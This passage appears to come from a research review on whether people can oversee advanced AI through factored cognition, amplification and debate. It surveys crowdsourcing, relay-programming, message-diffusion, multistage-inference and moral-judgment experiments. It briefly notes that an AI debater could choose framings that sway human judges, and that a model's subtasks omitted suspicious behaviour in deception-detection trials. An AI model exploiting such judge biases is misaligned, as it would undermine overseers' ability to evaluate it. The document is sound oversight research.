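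Crowds have also tried to piece together evidence that no single worker had seen in full. Li and North gave 325 workers a series of small tasks aimed at uncovering a fictional terrorist plot. Performance depended on the amount and quality of the information each worker received. Li and North note that most such systems still need an expert to step in when workers make mistakes.

In 2021, OpenAI used the upward half of this method to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise entire books. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. People supervised each level by writing sample summaries and comparing the model's attempts. At the higher levels, they read the summaries from the level below instead of the book, so they could give feedback in minutes.

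OpenAI had people read 40 recent books in full and rate the summaries out of seven. About 5% of the model's summaries scored six, roughly the average for summaries that people had written, and 15% scored five. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. The system passed no information back down, so a person judging the summary of an early chapter could not know which details would matter by the end of the book.

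Language models can now take in a whole novel at once, so summarising one no longer requires a tree. But a person who hasn't read the book still can't tell whether the summary is right. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers and applies older crowd methods, such as collecting several answers to the same question, to series of language-model calls.

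### Writing the questions

OpenAI's program divided books by length, and Verroios and Bernstein fixed the shape of their trees in advance, so neither project tested whether people can choose good subquestions. Soylent tested this on a small scale, with a feature that let users write their own instructions for workers. Five students and five administrative staff each saw an example of a finished job, such as a passage changed to the present tense, and wrote a request for it. One of the researchers wrote five more requests, and five workers carried out each one.

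On average, 88% of the workers understood a request and made an honest attempt at it, and about 71% produced flawless work. Requests that asked for two things caused trouble. When a user wanted a picture and proof that it had a Creative Commons licence, some workers found only the picture. Users had more success when they mentioned the licence in the title. They also already knew what a correct result looked like, an advantage that is rare in harder tasks.

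Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann's Turkomatic (2012) had crowd workers plan how to divide a task. Someone described a complex job, such as writing an essay, in ordinary language. A worker then decided whether it was small enough to do for the pay offered. If not, the worker split it into subtasks, which went to other workers under the same rule, and further workers combined the answers. Ought later proposed a similar process for factored cognition.

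In two evaluations, crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when the person who had requested the job could watch the planning and change the subtasks. That person knew what the whole job was for, while the workers writing the subtasks often did not. This is discouraging for oversight, because the person in charge may not understand the task well enough to correct the plan. AI models can also write poor subtasks. In the deception-detection trials, a model's subtasks left out the suspicious behavior.

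Revising the plan along the way seems to help. Mechanical Turk workers wrote better short stories when they alternated between choosing a broad goal and splitting it into small revisions than when they just kept improving a draft. The early goals did not have to be right, because the workers could replace them after reading what they had written.

Professional workers run into similar limits. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, organised paid experts into temporary teams that worked through linked tasks with planned handoffs. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, then studied 22 workers in six teams developing websites. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when the work required it. Retelny and colleagues argue that every sufficiently complex goal requires such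 changes, so fixed workflows may never be able to handle complex work. Six case studies can't establish a limit that general, but they show skilled people struggling with a plan made before the difficulties were known.

### Whether most hard problems can be divided

Alignment researchers disagree about whether factored cognition can work for hard problems in general. Sceptics point out that companies have always had strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work well, and still find it difficult. If a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, the sceptics expect the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. This is presumably because neither knows enough to ask the other all the right questions.

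Hardware projects are a similar example. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that customers need something slightly different. Only someone who knows about both parts of the project is likely to see such a solution. A team of ten engineers can find these solutions by constantly explaining things to one another. The sceptics think that a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would fail, because nobody would understand enough of the project to divide it sensibly.

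Large companies are also evidence for the other side, since they keep hiring people and achieve things no individual could. The sceptics answer that this is the wrong comparison. A hundred people can get more done in a month than one person, if only because any one of them could do the whole job alone. Factored cognition requires the group to succeed when nobody does more than a small piece. Assembly lines show that some work can be divided this way, but a general method has to divide every subproblem. If 99% of subproblems could be divided well, a task containing 100 of them would succeed only 37% of the time, assuming failures are independent and nobody can repair them.

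Defenders of factored cognition reply that human organisations are a poor guide to a tree of AI copies. Employees have their own interests, and standard economic theories attribute much of firms' inefficiency to conflicts between those interests. Copies of a single well-trained model would have fewer such conflicts. But people with the same goals can still find it hard to coordinate. The sceptics have seen this in startups of about twenty people. During the Covid pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They trusted each other to be honest, but they had no quick way to tell each other how much an outing was worth. They solved the problem by charging themselves a fee for each unit of infection risk.

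AI labour could also be cheap enough for a tree of AI systems to add as many coordinators as it needed, whereas a company has to economise on managers. After 100 rounds of amplification in which each copy asks two subquestions, the result would approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members. Sceptics point out that bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow, and see no reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes.

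The sceptics are more receptive to an argument about preparation. A human organisation has to teach a new procedure to every member, so elaborate procedures take a lot of training. Developers who use one AI model throughout the tree need to work out the procedure only once. Ought had people work on programming puzzles in short turns, passing each puzzle along to the next person. Some defenders had correctly predicted that people would do badly, and thought longer turns and a better protocol would have helped. The sceptics replied that if protocols matter this much, testing them on people should be a high priority.

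Soylent gives the defenders some support, since it got useful edits out of careless strangers by changing only the procedure. But its designers understood editing and could tell which procedures worked by reading the results. Developers dividing a task beyond human ability would find it much harder to tell a good procedure from a bad one.

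## Passing work and conclusions down a long chain

In a chain, each person starts from the previous person's work, so an early mistake reaches everyone further along unless somebody notices it. When people work in parallel on separate parts of a task, one person's mistake need not affect the others. Long arguments are often like chains, because each conclusion rests on earlier ones that the reader accepts without rechecking.

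### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment that used the programming puzzles Ought's sceptics and defenders argued about. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the code and a shared notes document. This continued until a player computed the answer, which the website could confirm.

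In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Together, the players spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, so people working alone for the same time would probably have solved many more than four. But nobody ran that comparison, and the players spread their time unevenly, so that only 25 problems reached more than five people. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

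Reading the notes used up much of each turn. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, reading took this player's entire ten-minute turn. The player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players started labelling their notes and crossing out dead ends so that the next person would know what to skip.

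Finding a mistake is rarely a job of that kind. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one faulty line of code survived to the end. The program kept a record of which digits a number contained, and this line marked the first digit as missing. To find the fault, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which was hard in ten minutes. Adding to the program was easier than checking it, so later players kept building on the error. Project Euler would have rejected a wrong answer, but on a question that nobody can check, the last player might have reported one without knowing.

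Goldhaber and Evans trace only this error through a chain, so their experiment doesn't estimate how often wrong notes spread.

### A message that decayed and an argument that survived

Experiments in which people pass on a message give better measurements. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed the chemical with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on, but only the first person saw the articles.

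In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next person, and only three reached the last, all three distorted. People along the way introduced seven new items, two of which reached the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start. After that, each item had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every handover, whatever kind of information it was. The chains also came to focus on different topics, with one ending up on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

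Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones, so the balance between them shifted as information moved down the chain. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24% of the alarming statements were left at the tenth position, but only 11% of the reassuring ones. People who considered triclosan dangerous tended to pass on more of the alarming statements, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved their own opinions toward the slant of what they heard. Someone late in the chain could therefore have a definite opinion about triclosan while knowing very few facts about it.

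An argument held up much better in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017), which used a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

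Each participant answered the puzzle, read an argument for the right answer by someone in the previous group, then answered again and wrote their own argument. After eight generations, the arguments were as convincing as they had been at the start. People seemed to rebuild the argument in their own words instead of memorising it. In a follow-up, among people who began with the usual wrong answer, incomplete arguments persuaded 22% and complete ones persuaded 50%. But 18 of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument wrote a complete one themselves.

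The conclusion spread much less well without a correct argument. When the researchers told participants that 45 out of 50 people had chosen the right answer, nobody who had started with the usual wrong answer switched. When the researchers instead told participants directly that the answer was yes, 39% accepted it, but only 7 of those 22 people could give a complete argument for it. The researchers then showed some of this group's faulty arguments to 35 new people who had the wrong answer, and only one of those people ended up with both the right answer and a correct justification.

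Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the argument survived and the news about triclosan did not. The argument was a few sentences long, whereas the first person in a triclosan chain had dozens of facts to pass on. Participants with the puzzle were also trying to convince someone, while those discussing triclosan had no particular goal. Claidière and colleagues point out that when the psychologist Frederic Bartlett passed longer arguments down a chain in the 1930s, almost nothing was left after a few retellings. His participants had to memorise arguments that had no particular relevance to them.

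Probably more important, everyone could see the puzzle, so a reader could compare each sentence of an argument with the original facts and work out any missing part. People can't recover a forgotten fact about triclosan through reasoning.

The researchers also chose which arguments to pass on, taking only complete, correct ones from people who had first got the puzzle wrong. Roughly fourteen people read each argument, and the chain could continue as long as one of them wrote a suitable new one. In the follow-up, only 33% of the people who began with the usual wrong answer wrote a complete, correct argument after reading one. A good argument therefore seems to stay good when it passes between people who understand it, but most of these readers did not understand it well enough to write their own. Selecting the arguments also required someone who already knew the right answer, and an oversight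 scheme usually has no such person.

Passing on wrong or incomplete reasoning can even do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people improved a tool one after another and could pass only limited information to the next person. Those who received a theory of how the tool worked sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too early.

### Treating a probable conclusion as certain

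The puzzle has a proof, but most conclusions that people pass on are only probable. The next person ought to keep that doubt in mind when drawing further conclusions. Suppose someone sees a furry animal in the distance and thinks there is a 70% chance it is a rabbit and a 30% chance it is a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the chance that this animal will hop is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.566, or about 57%.

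Someone who settles on "rabbit" and forgets about the skunk will say 80%. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) describes the idea that people reason this way. In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, the US Army psychologist Edgar Johnson (1974) separates two versions of the mistake. In the "as if" version, people treat an unreliable report as perfectly reliable. In the "best guess" version, they work out what would follow if the report were true, then lower their confidence somewhat because it might not be.

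The rabbit example comes from *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015). In one of its experiments, people read that a lake had lost two kinds of animal. A single species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could have caused one loss each. Most participants thought the single species at least as likely as the pair, and on average those participants gave it a 66% chance and the pair 34%.

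Participants then estimated the chance that bacteria were multiplying in the lake. When the researchers changed the text so that the likelier explanation "usually" led to bacteria instead of "occasionally", the average estimate rose from 60% to 71%. The same change to the less likely explanation had no effect (60% and 59%), so people ignored an explanation they had just given about a one-in-three chance. The same psychologists later ran eight studies for *Belief digitization* and again found that people treated uncertain information as either true or false when they reasoned from it.

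The mistake of taking the previous conclusion as a fact would grow along a chain. Suppose a conclusion depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The conclusion is then 33% likely to be right. If each person makes this mistake and considers only their own step, the fifth person will report 80%.

Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, found a tendency in this direction among 18 soldiers who had to estimate what type of division an unidentified military unit was. In some problems, the soldiers had information about the division itself. In others, they had information only about one of its battalions, or about a company within a battalion, and had to reason upward through one or two intermediate stages. The more stages there were, the more extreme their estimates became compared with the correct ones.

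People can also be too cautious about indirect evidence. When Johnson gave 22 soldiers reports from sources of known reliability, they generally drew weaker conclusions than the evidence justified. They became less cautious relative to the correct answer as the sources got worse, and with the least reliable source they were generally overconfident. Their main failing was adjusting too little for unreliability. A long chain of doubtful steps resembles the worst source, so overconfidence seems most likely there.

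Writing the probabilities down helps. Johnson, Merchant and Keil found that people could take both possibilities into account when they had all the necessary numbers in front of them. Johnson and Halpin recommended letting people judge each piece of evidence while a computer combined the judgments. They tried this with intelligence officers, who read 50 messages about an enemy force and had to predict whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Officers using the system tended to recognise the enemy's choice earlier and give it a higher probability. However, the researchers had supplied the probabilities linking the stages and warned that this may have biased the comparison.

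In these experiments, the same person made every inference in a chain. If someone else took over partway, they might forget the first person's doubt entirely, or they might question a conclusion that the first person had stopped questioning. A handover note that gave the second most likely explanation and its probability would at least make the doubt harder to overlook.

### How many levels people can follow

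Sometimes a person has to keep several levels of a chain in mind at once. To decide whether to trust a note, a relay player might ask what its author thought an earlier player had meant. Psychologists usually study this ability with stories about people's beliefs. Earlier experiments suggested that most adults could follow four or five levels, far more than the one or two people typically manage in strategic games.

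In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) suspected that the earlier questions were too easy to answer correctly by accident. The correct answer to one nine-level question was "false", but a participant who followed only part of the sequence, from either end, would also have answered "false" in 14 of the 16 possible cases.

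Researchers wrote new stories in which stopping early usually led to a different answer. In one, a family keeps moving a child's drawing, and each person knows about only some of the moves. Participants had to work out where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks the drawing is. They could reread the story while answering, and chose from seven options, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. They were right 80% of the time on older stories with five levels, but only 17% of the time on the new ones.

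A second group scored 15% on the new stories. Another group scored 45% after the researchers offered £10 for getting everything right, encouraged people to take their time, and led them up to the hard question one level at a time. Even with this help, most people got both stories right only at the first two levels.

The number of possibilities increases quickly with each level. If two people play hide-and-seek with two hiding places, an observer has four beliefs to consider at the first level and 64 by the fifth. Following an argument may be easier than tracking these beliefs, because a reader can often accept one step and forget how it was reached. The experiments had only about 30 people in each condition and tested beliefs about beliefs, so two levels is not an established limit for reasoning in general. The finding is still a reason to avoid questions that require a judge to keep several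 people's views in mind at once.

The older stories also suggest that if a judge can get the right answer on a test by following half of the reasoning, a high score is little evidence that the judge could follow all of it.

### A model of loss and repair

A simple model helps in thinking about chains longer than the ones people have tested. Suppose the work is either right or wrong at each point. At every handover, right work becomes wrong with probability *a*, and wrong work becomes right with probability *b*. If the work starts out right, the chance that it is still right after *n* handovers is

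*b*/(*a* + *b*) + [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ.

If *a* + *b* is less than 1, the second term shrinks with each handover, so accuracy approaches *b*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows what happens when *a* is 5%.

| Handovers | Starts right, no repair | Starts right, *b* = 10% | Starts wrong, *b* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 81% | 37% |
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 54% |
| 20 | 36% | 68% | 64% |
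| 50 | 8% | 67% | 67% |

Without repair, even a small rate of loss eventually leaves almost nothing correct. With repair, accuracy settles at two-thirds, and after twenty handovers it hardly matters whether the first person was right. Halving the error rate *a* or doubling the repair rate *b* would raise the long-run figure to 80%. Over a short chain that starts out right, preventing mistakes helps more than repairing them. After five handovers, halving *a* gives 90% accuracy, while doubling *b* gives 85%.

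In these terms, the triclosan chains had a loss rate of about 20% for each fact and almost no repair, since nobody after the first person had read the articles. In the puzzle experiment, anyone could have found the argument independently. In Claidière and colleagues' own model, 10% of people do so, which makes *b* 10%. The rest each read one argument from the previous generation, and a correct one convinces some share of them well enough to pass it on. If that share is 90%, *a* is 9% and long-run accuracy is 53%. At the 33% measured in their follow-up, *a* would be about 60% and accuracy only 14%, barely above the 10% expected if nobody passed anything on.

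Letting people see several arguments helps a great deal. In the same model, if each person reads three arguments and a correct one convinces half of the people who don't already have the right answer, about half the population ends up with the right answer. But the model assumes that a wrong argument never persuades anyone to give up a right answer. This is plausible for a short logic puzzle but much less so when someone is deliberately arguing for the wrong side.

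Most of the evidence comes from short chains. Moussaïd and colleagues analysed ten positions, Claidière and colleagues ran eight generations, and Johnson and Halpin's soldiers dealt with at most two intermediate stages. Within those lengths, the results give some support for treating the rates as constant. After the first few people, about 20% of the remaining facts about triclosan were lost at each handover, and the puzzle arguments showed no measurable decline. If the 20% rate continued, a fact that had reached the third person would have about a 2% chance of reaching the twentieth. Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated 50 handovers and found that messages usually became strongly positive or strongly negative, but this result depends on their assumptions about how speakers change a message.

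The relay gives reason to doubt that the rates stay constant over longer chains. As the notes and code grow, a newcomer has more to read in the same ten minutes and less time to look for mistakes, so *b* probably falls. Treating earlier conclusions as certain would lower it further, because people rarely check conclusions they don't doubt. An estimate of *b* from the first few handovers could be too high for the fortieth.

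## Judging imagined cases far from experience

In most of the experiments so far, somebody knew the right answer. Project Euler could confirm a solution, and Ought's experts knew which claims about a film were false because they had made them up. But nobody can look up the answer to a question about a situation that has never arisen. If an AI system proposes an untried way to run a country's hospitals, the judge has to imagine the result and decide whether it would be acceptable, perhaps by weighing things that people have never had to trade off against each other.

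Oversight schemes can make such questions stranger. In a debate, an advocate who wants to settle one consideration may ask the judge to hold everything else fixed. For example, the advocate might ask whether it would matter that no later generation could undo a plan if the plan harmed nobody and made everyone richer. Philosophers isolate considerations in the same way when they write thought experiments, so studies of thought experiments are the nearest available evidence on how people would handle such leaf questions.

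Even without an answer key, researchers can check whether people give the same answer when the cases are reordered or reworded, whether they keep that answer after reflection, and whether it matches what they do in real cases. Passing these checks doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge who approves every plan is perfectly consistent. Failing them is more informative, because if the right answer doesn't depend on the wording, anyone who would answer differently under two wordings would be wrong at least once.

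### Professional philosophers and the order of the cases

Much of this research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, a bystander can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop the car only by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. Most people accept diverting the car and reject pushing the man.

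Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases like this to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People judged Switch more harshly if they had just read Push, and the order affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of achieving it, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the car. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Among philosophers for whom the order of another pair of cases favored the same answer, the figures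 were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel interprets these results to mean that many philosophers reached a verdict on the cases and then picked a principle to justify it.

A larger experiment did not replicate that finding. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

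The effect of order on ratings of the cases themselves clearly replicated. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from somewhat good to slightly bad. The average rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which order changes people's views only of acts they normally accept, and only right after they consider a case they reject.

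Reflection did not reduce the order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the others. The extra thought did change their answers, since they were less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% against 54%). But 98 seconds is very little time by a philosopher's standards, and nobody discussed the cases with anyone else, so the experiment doesn't show what a week of argument would do.

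Knowing the cases did not help either. Among the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine, and 20% considered themselves experts on them. Of the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The sample of 99 specialists is too small to establish that the order affected them more than their colleagues, but there is no sign that it affected them less.

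Changing the wording had a larger effect than changing the order. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. Among philosophers who saw such a case first, 32% chose the gamble when the text mentioned lives saved and 79% when it mentioned deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this effect than college students.

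The gap of 47 percentage points means that at least 47% of the philosophers would have changed their answer with the wording. If exactly one of the programmes is right, at least 23% of their answers across the two wordings were wrong. But the programmes save the same number of people on average, so a person could reasonably have no preference between them, and the wording may only have affected which one they picked.

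Some judgments were much more stable. Whatever the order, only 2% of participants rated Switch as worse than the case they compared it with, which was either Push or a version where the bystander drops a man through a trapdoor. The rest disagreed about whether the two acts were equally bad. An oversight scheme might therefore get steadier answers by asking which of two plans is worse than by asking whether each one is acceptable. It could also show the plans to different judges in different orders to find out when the order matters.

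### Changing the case before answering it

A thought experiment works only if people accept its facts. In Push, the man's body will stop the railway car, but a reader may doubt it. A reader who thinks the body has a 15% chance of stopping the car expects that pushing him will save 0.75 lives on average (15% of five) and kill one person. That reader may refuse to push even if they don't object to using someone as a means.

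Readers do seem to make this kind of substitution. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. People used their own estimates of what would happen even when the text told them explicitly, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments. Shou and Song had likewise found, in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, that people's beliefs about the outcomes differed between cases resembling Switch and Push and were associated with their choices. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, most estimates were below 100% although the instructions said that the outcomes "will" happen. People were also more confident that the five would survive in impersonal cases, like Switch, than in personal ones, like Push. The associations alone don't show whether the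 belief or the moral judgment came first, since someone who finds pushing repugnant might then decide that it wouldn't work.

People also reinterpret the question. *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes what happened when the philosopher Kyle Thompson repeated an influential experiment on whether people can have a duty to do something impossible. In the story, Brown agrees to meet a friend at the cinema at 6:00 but decides not to go, and waits at home until it is too late to arrive on time. Participants agreed that Brown could no longer get there by 6:00, but also tended to agree that he ought to get there by 6:00. Taken at face value, these answers mean that someone can have a duty to do the impossible.

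Thompson asked participants to think aloud and then interviewed them. Some took the question to mean that Brown ought to *try* to get there. Others meant that he should have left at 5:45, when he could still have arrived on time. By Thompson's count, almost 90% of the participants accepted the principle they had seemed to reject in their ratings.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied that this is a problem for one way of interpreting ratings, not for experiments in general. Many experiments compare two versions of a story that differ in one respect, so researchers don't need to infer a principle from any single answer. Thompson answered that such a comparison still assumes the versions differ only in the way the researcher intended. The studies of probability support Thompson, because moving from Switch to Push changes both how the person dies and what readers think will happen.

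However, misreading can't fully explain the effect of wording. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme a sensible choice under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this reading should have had the same effect wherever the case appeared in the order. Instead, the wording people saw first shifted their answers to the next case toward the answers usually given under that first wording.

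Whether disbelief is a fault depends on the question. A judge should doubt an AI system's claim that a plan will work. But if the system's question is what would matter *supposing* the plan worked, the same doubt distorts the answer, and a yes or no doesn't show that it has. Judges could instead state how likely they think each outcome is and, separately, how good or bad it would be. Johnson and Halpin suggested a similar approach for chains of inference, in which people judge the pieces and a computer combines them.

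### Imagined choices and real ones

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a trolley problem in a laboratory. Each student saw one cage with five mice and another with one mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students didn't know that no mouse would be shocked. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Of another 83 who only read about it, 34% said they would not press it.

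The students had also rated ten written dilemmas. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one to save several in these dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse case. Their ratings did not detectably predict what students did with the real button, but students who had favoured sacrifice in the written dilemmas had fewer doubts and less discomfort when they pressed it.

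Assuming that people are more willing to act than they think would not always correct for this. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe an earlier experiment of their own in which fewer participants acted when the choice was real than said they would when it was imaginary. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal. In the imaginary case, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would do it, compared with 80% and 49% who did it in the real one.

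Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed the mice were in danger. Afterwards, the students said they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would come. Bostyn and colleagues reported in the original paper that most students had felt very uncomfortable, and that accounting for their scepticism did not change the results.

A later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, removed the doubt by using real shocks and human volunteers. Its 794 participants chose whether a painful shock would go to two people or to a third person instead. Their answers to written dilemmas predicted their behavior moderately well, according to the paper, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the link "only very modest". The mouse experiment found no detectable link, a result that therefore looks too pessimistic.

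Behavior is an imperfect test of judgments about what is right. Colman and colleagues object that the mouse experiment asked what people would do, whereas most trolley research asks what is right. A judge could correctly decide that an AI system should redirect the shock and still be unable to press the button themselves. When a judgment about how a system ought to act doesn't match people's behavior, the judgment should be re-examined, but either one could be mistaken.

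### Why an answer shifts

An unstable answer can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the judge has failed to imagine the case. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people who have never faced a dilemma differ in how well they can picture it from a written description. Colman and colleagues mention research on a "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people misjudge what they will want under strong emotion. If failed imagination is the problem, a simulation or a conversation with someone who has been through something similar should change the judge's answer and make it more stable. More vividness is not always better, since a film of one victim could make a judge forget a thousand others.

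At other times, the judge can picture the situation but doesn't accept its premises, like the readers who doubted that a body would stop a railway car. The answer is then useless, even though the judge's values may be settled. Extra detail could make the problem worse by giving the judge more to doubt. It is better to ask what the judge thinks will happen and to have them restate the question, as Thompson did.

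The hardest situation is when the judge understands the case and accepts it as described but still has no settled view. The order or wording then helps create one. More careful questioning can't recover an answer that didn't exist, and averaging over many judges wouldn't show what people value. The accurate conclusion is that people haven't decided. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are consistent with this, at least for philosophers who knew the cases well and had time to consider other descriptions of them. But the experiment didn't measure what participants believed would happen, so it can't rule out the other causes.

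People can change their answer because the situation has changed, even when their values haven't. About a third of the participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reversed their decision when they faced the same choice again. Most of them did so to spread the pain fairly, because some of the volunteers had already received a shock.

### Machery's argument and the replies to it

The philosopher Edouard Machery makes a general argument against relying on judgments of this kind in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). Experiments have found that people's verdicts on many philosophical cases vary with things that have nothing to do with the truth, such as the order of presentation, the wording and the reader's culture. Machery concludes that those verdicts are unreliable. He attributes this to features that most philosophical cases share, and argues that philosophers should therefore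 expect verdicts on untested cases to be unreliable too, and suspend judgment about those cases.

Machery identifies three features of philosophical cases that everyday cases usually lack. Philosophical cases describe unusual situations, and they mix details that matter with colourful ones that don't. They also separate things that normally go together. In Push, for example, the violent act is the one that saves the most lives. These differences let him reject judgments about philosophical cases without distrusting human judgment altogether.

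If he is right, the consequences for oversight are serious, because a leaf question about an unprecedented plan could easily have all of these features. A scheme that breaks a question into isolated considerations routinely separates things that normally go together.

One reply is that experiments on untrained people don't discredit experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that this defence was easy to test and that Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results went against it. However, they tested only a few famous cases, chosen because most philosophers would know them, so their results give only limited support to Machery's inference from tested cases to untested ones. The philosophers' familiarity with the trolley problem also counts against the idea that strangeness alone makes judgments unreliable, unless reading about a case many times is no substitute for living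 through it and learning how it turned out.

Demaree-Cotton gave another reply in a 2016 article, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, a year before Machery's book. She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions. She argued that a statistically significant effect can be small, and that reliability depends on how likely the framing is to change a person's answer. On her reading of the experiments, most people would have given the same answer under either framing, so the effects were too small to make moral intuitions unreliable.

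The 2015 trolley results fit her argument fairly well. Of all participants, 24% rated Switch and Push the same in one order and 45% did in the other. The order may have changed the answers of as few as 21%, though the share could be higher because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals. The disaster cases fit much less well, since the wording changed the answers of at least 47% of the philosophers.

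Her argument also concerns framing that people meet by chance. In an oversight scheme, an AI system may choose the framing, and training will favour whichever one wins. An effect that changes one verdict in five would then push all of those verdicts the same way instead of adding noise. It would also matter more on close questions, where a shift of 20 points is enough to turn a minority into a majority.

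Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks people should give more weight to judgments based on consequences when a problem is unfamiliar. As Dale and Gawronski summarise his view in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, people's refusal to sacrifice one person for several depends partly on whether the act involves personal force, which he considers morally irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants did rate pushing a man as worse than dropping him through a trapdoor (5.3 against 4.5), although the outcomes were the same. But the order of the cases had the largest effect on judgments of Switch, where people usually choose the option with the better consequences. Judgments based on consequences may be easier to defend, but these results don't suggest that they are more stable.

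### Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving on unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, the LessWrong reader who had doubted that Ought's results were conclusive, worries more broadly that people's values and habits of thought may not work outside the limited range of situations in which they developed. A machine-learning system can fail on inputs unlike those it learned from, and Dai thinks that people can too. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, mention a similar possibility in psychology, that mental processes adapted to everyday environments do badly in unusual ones.

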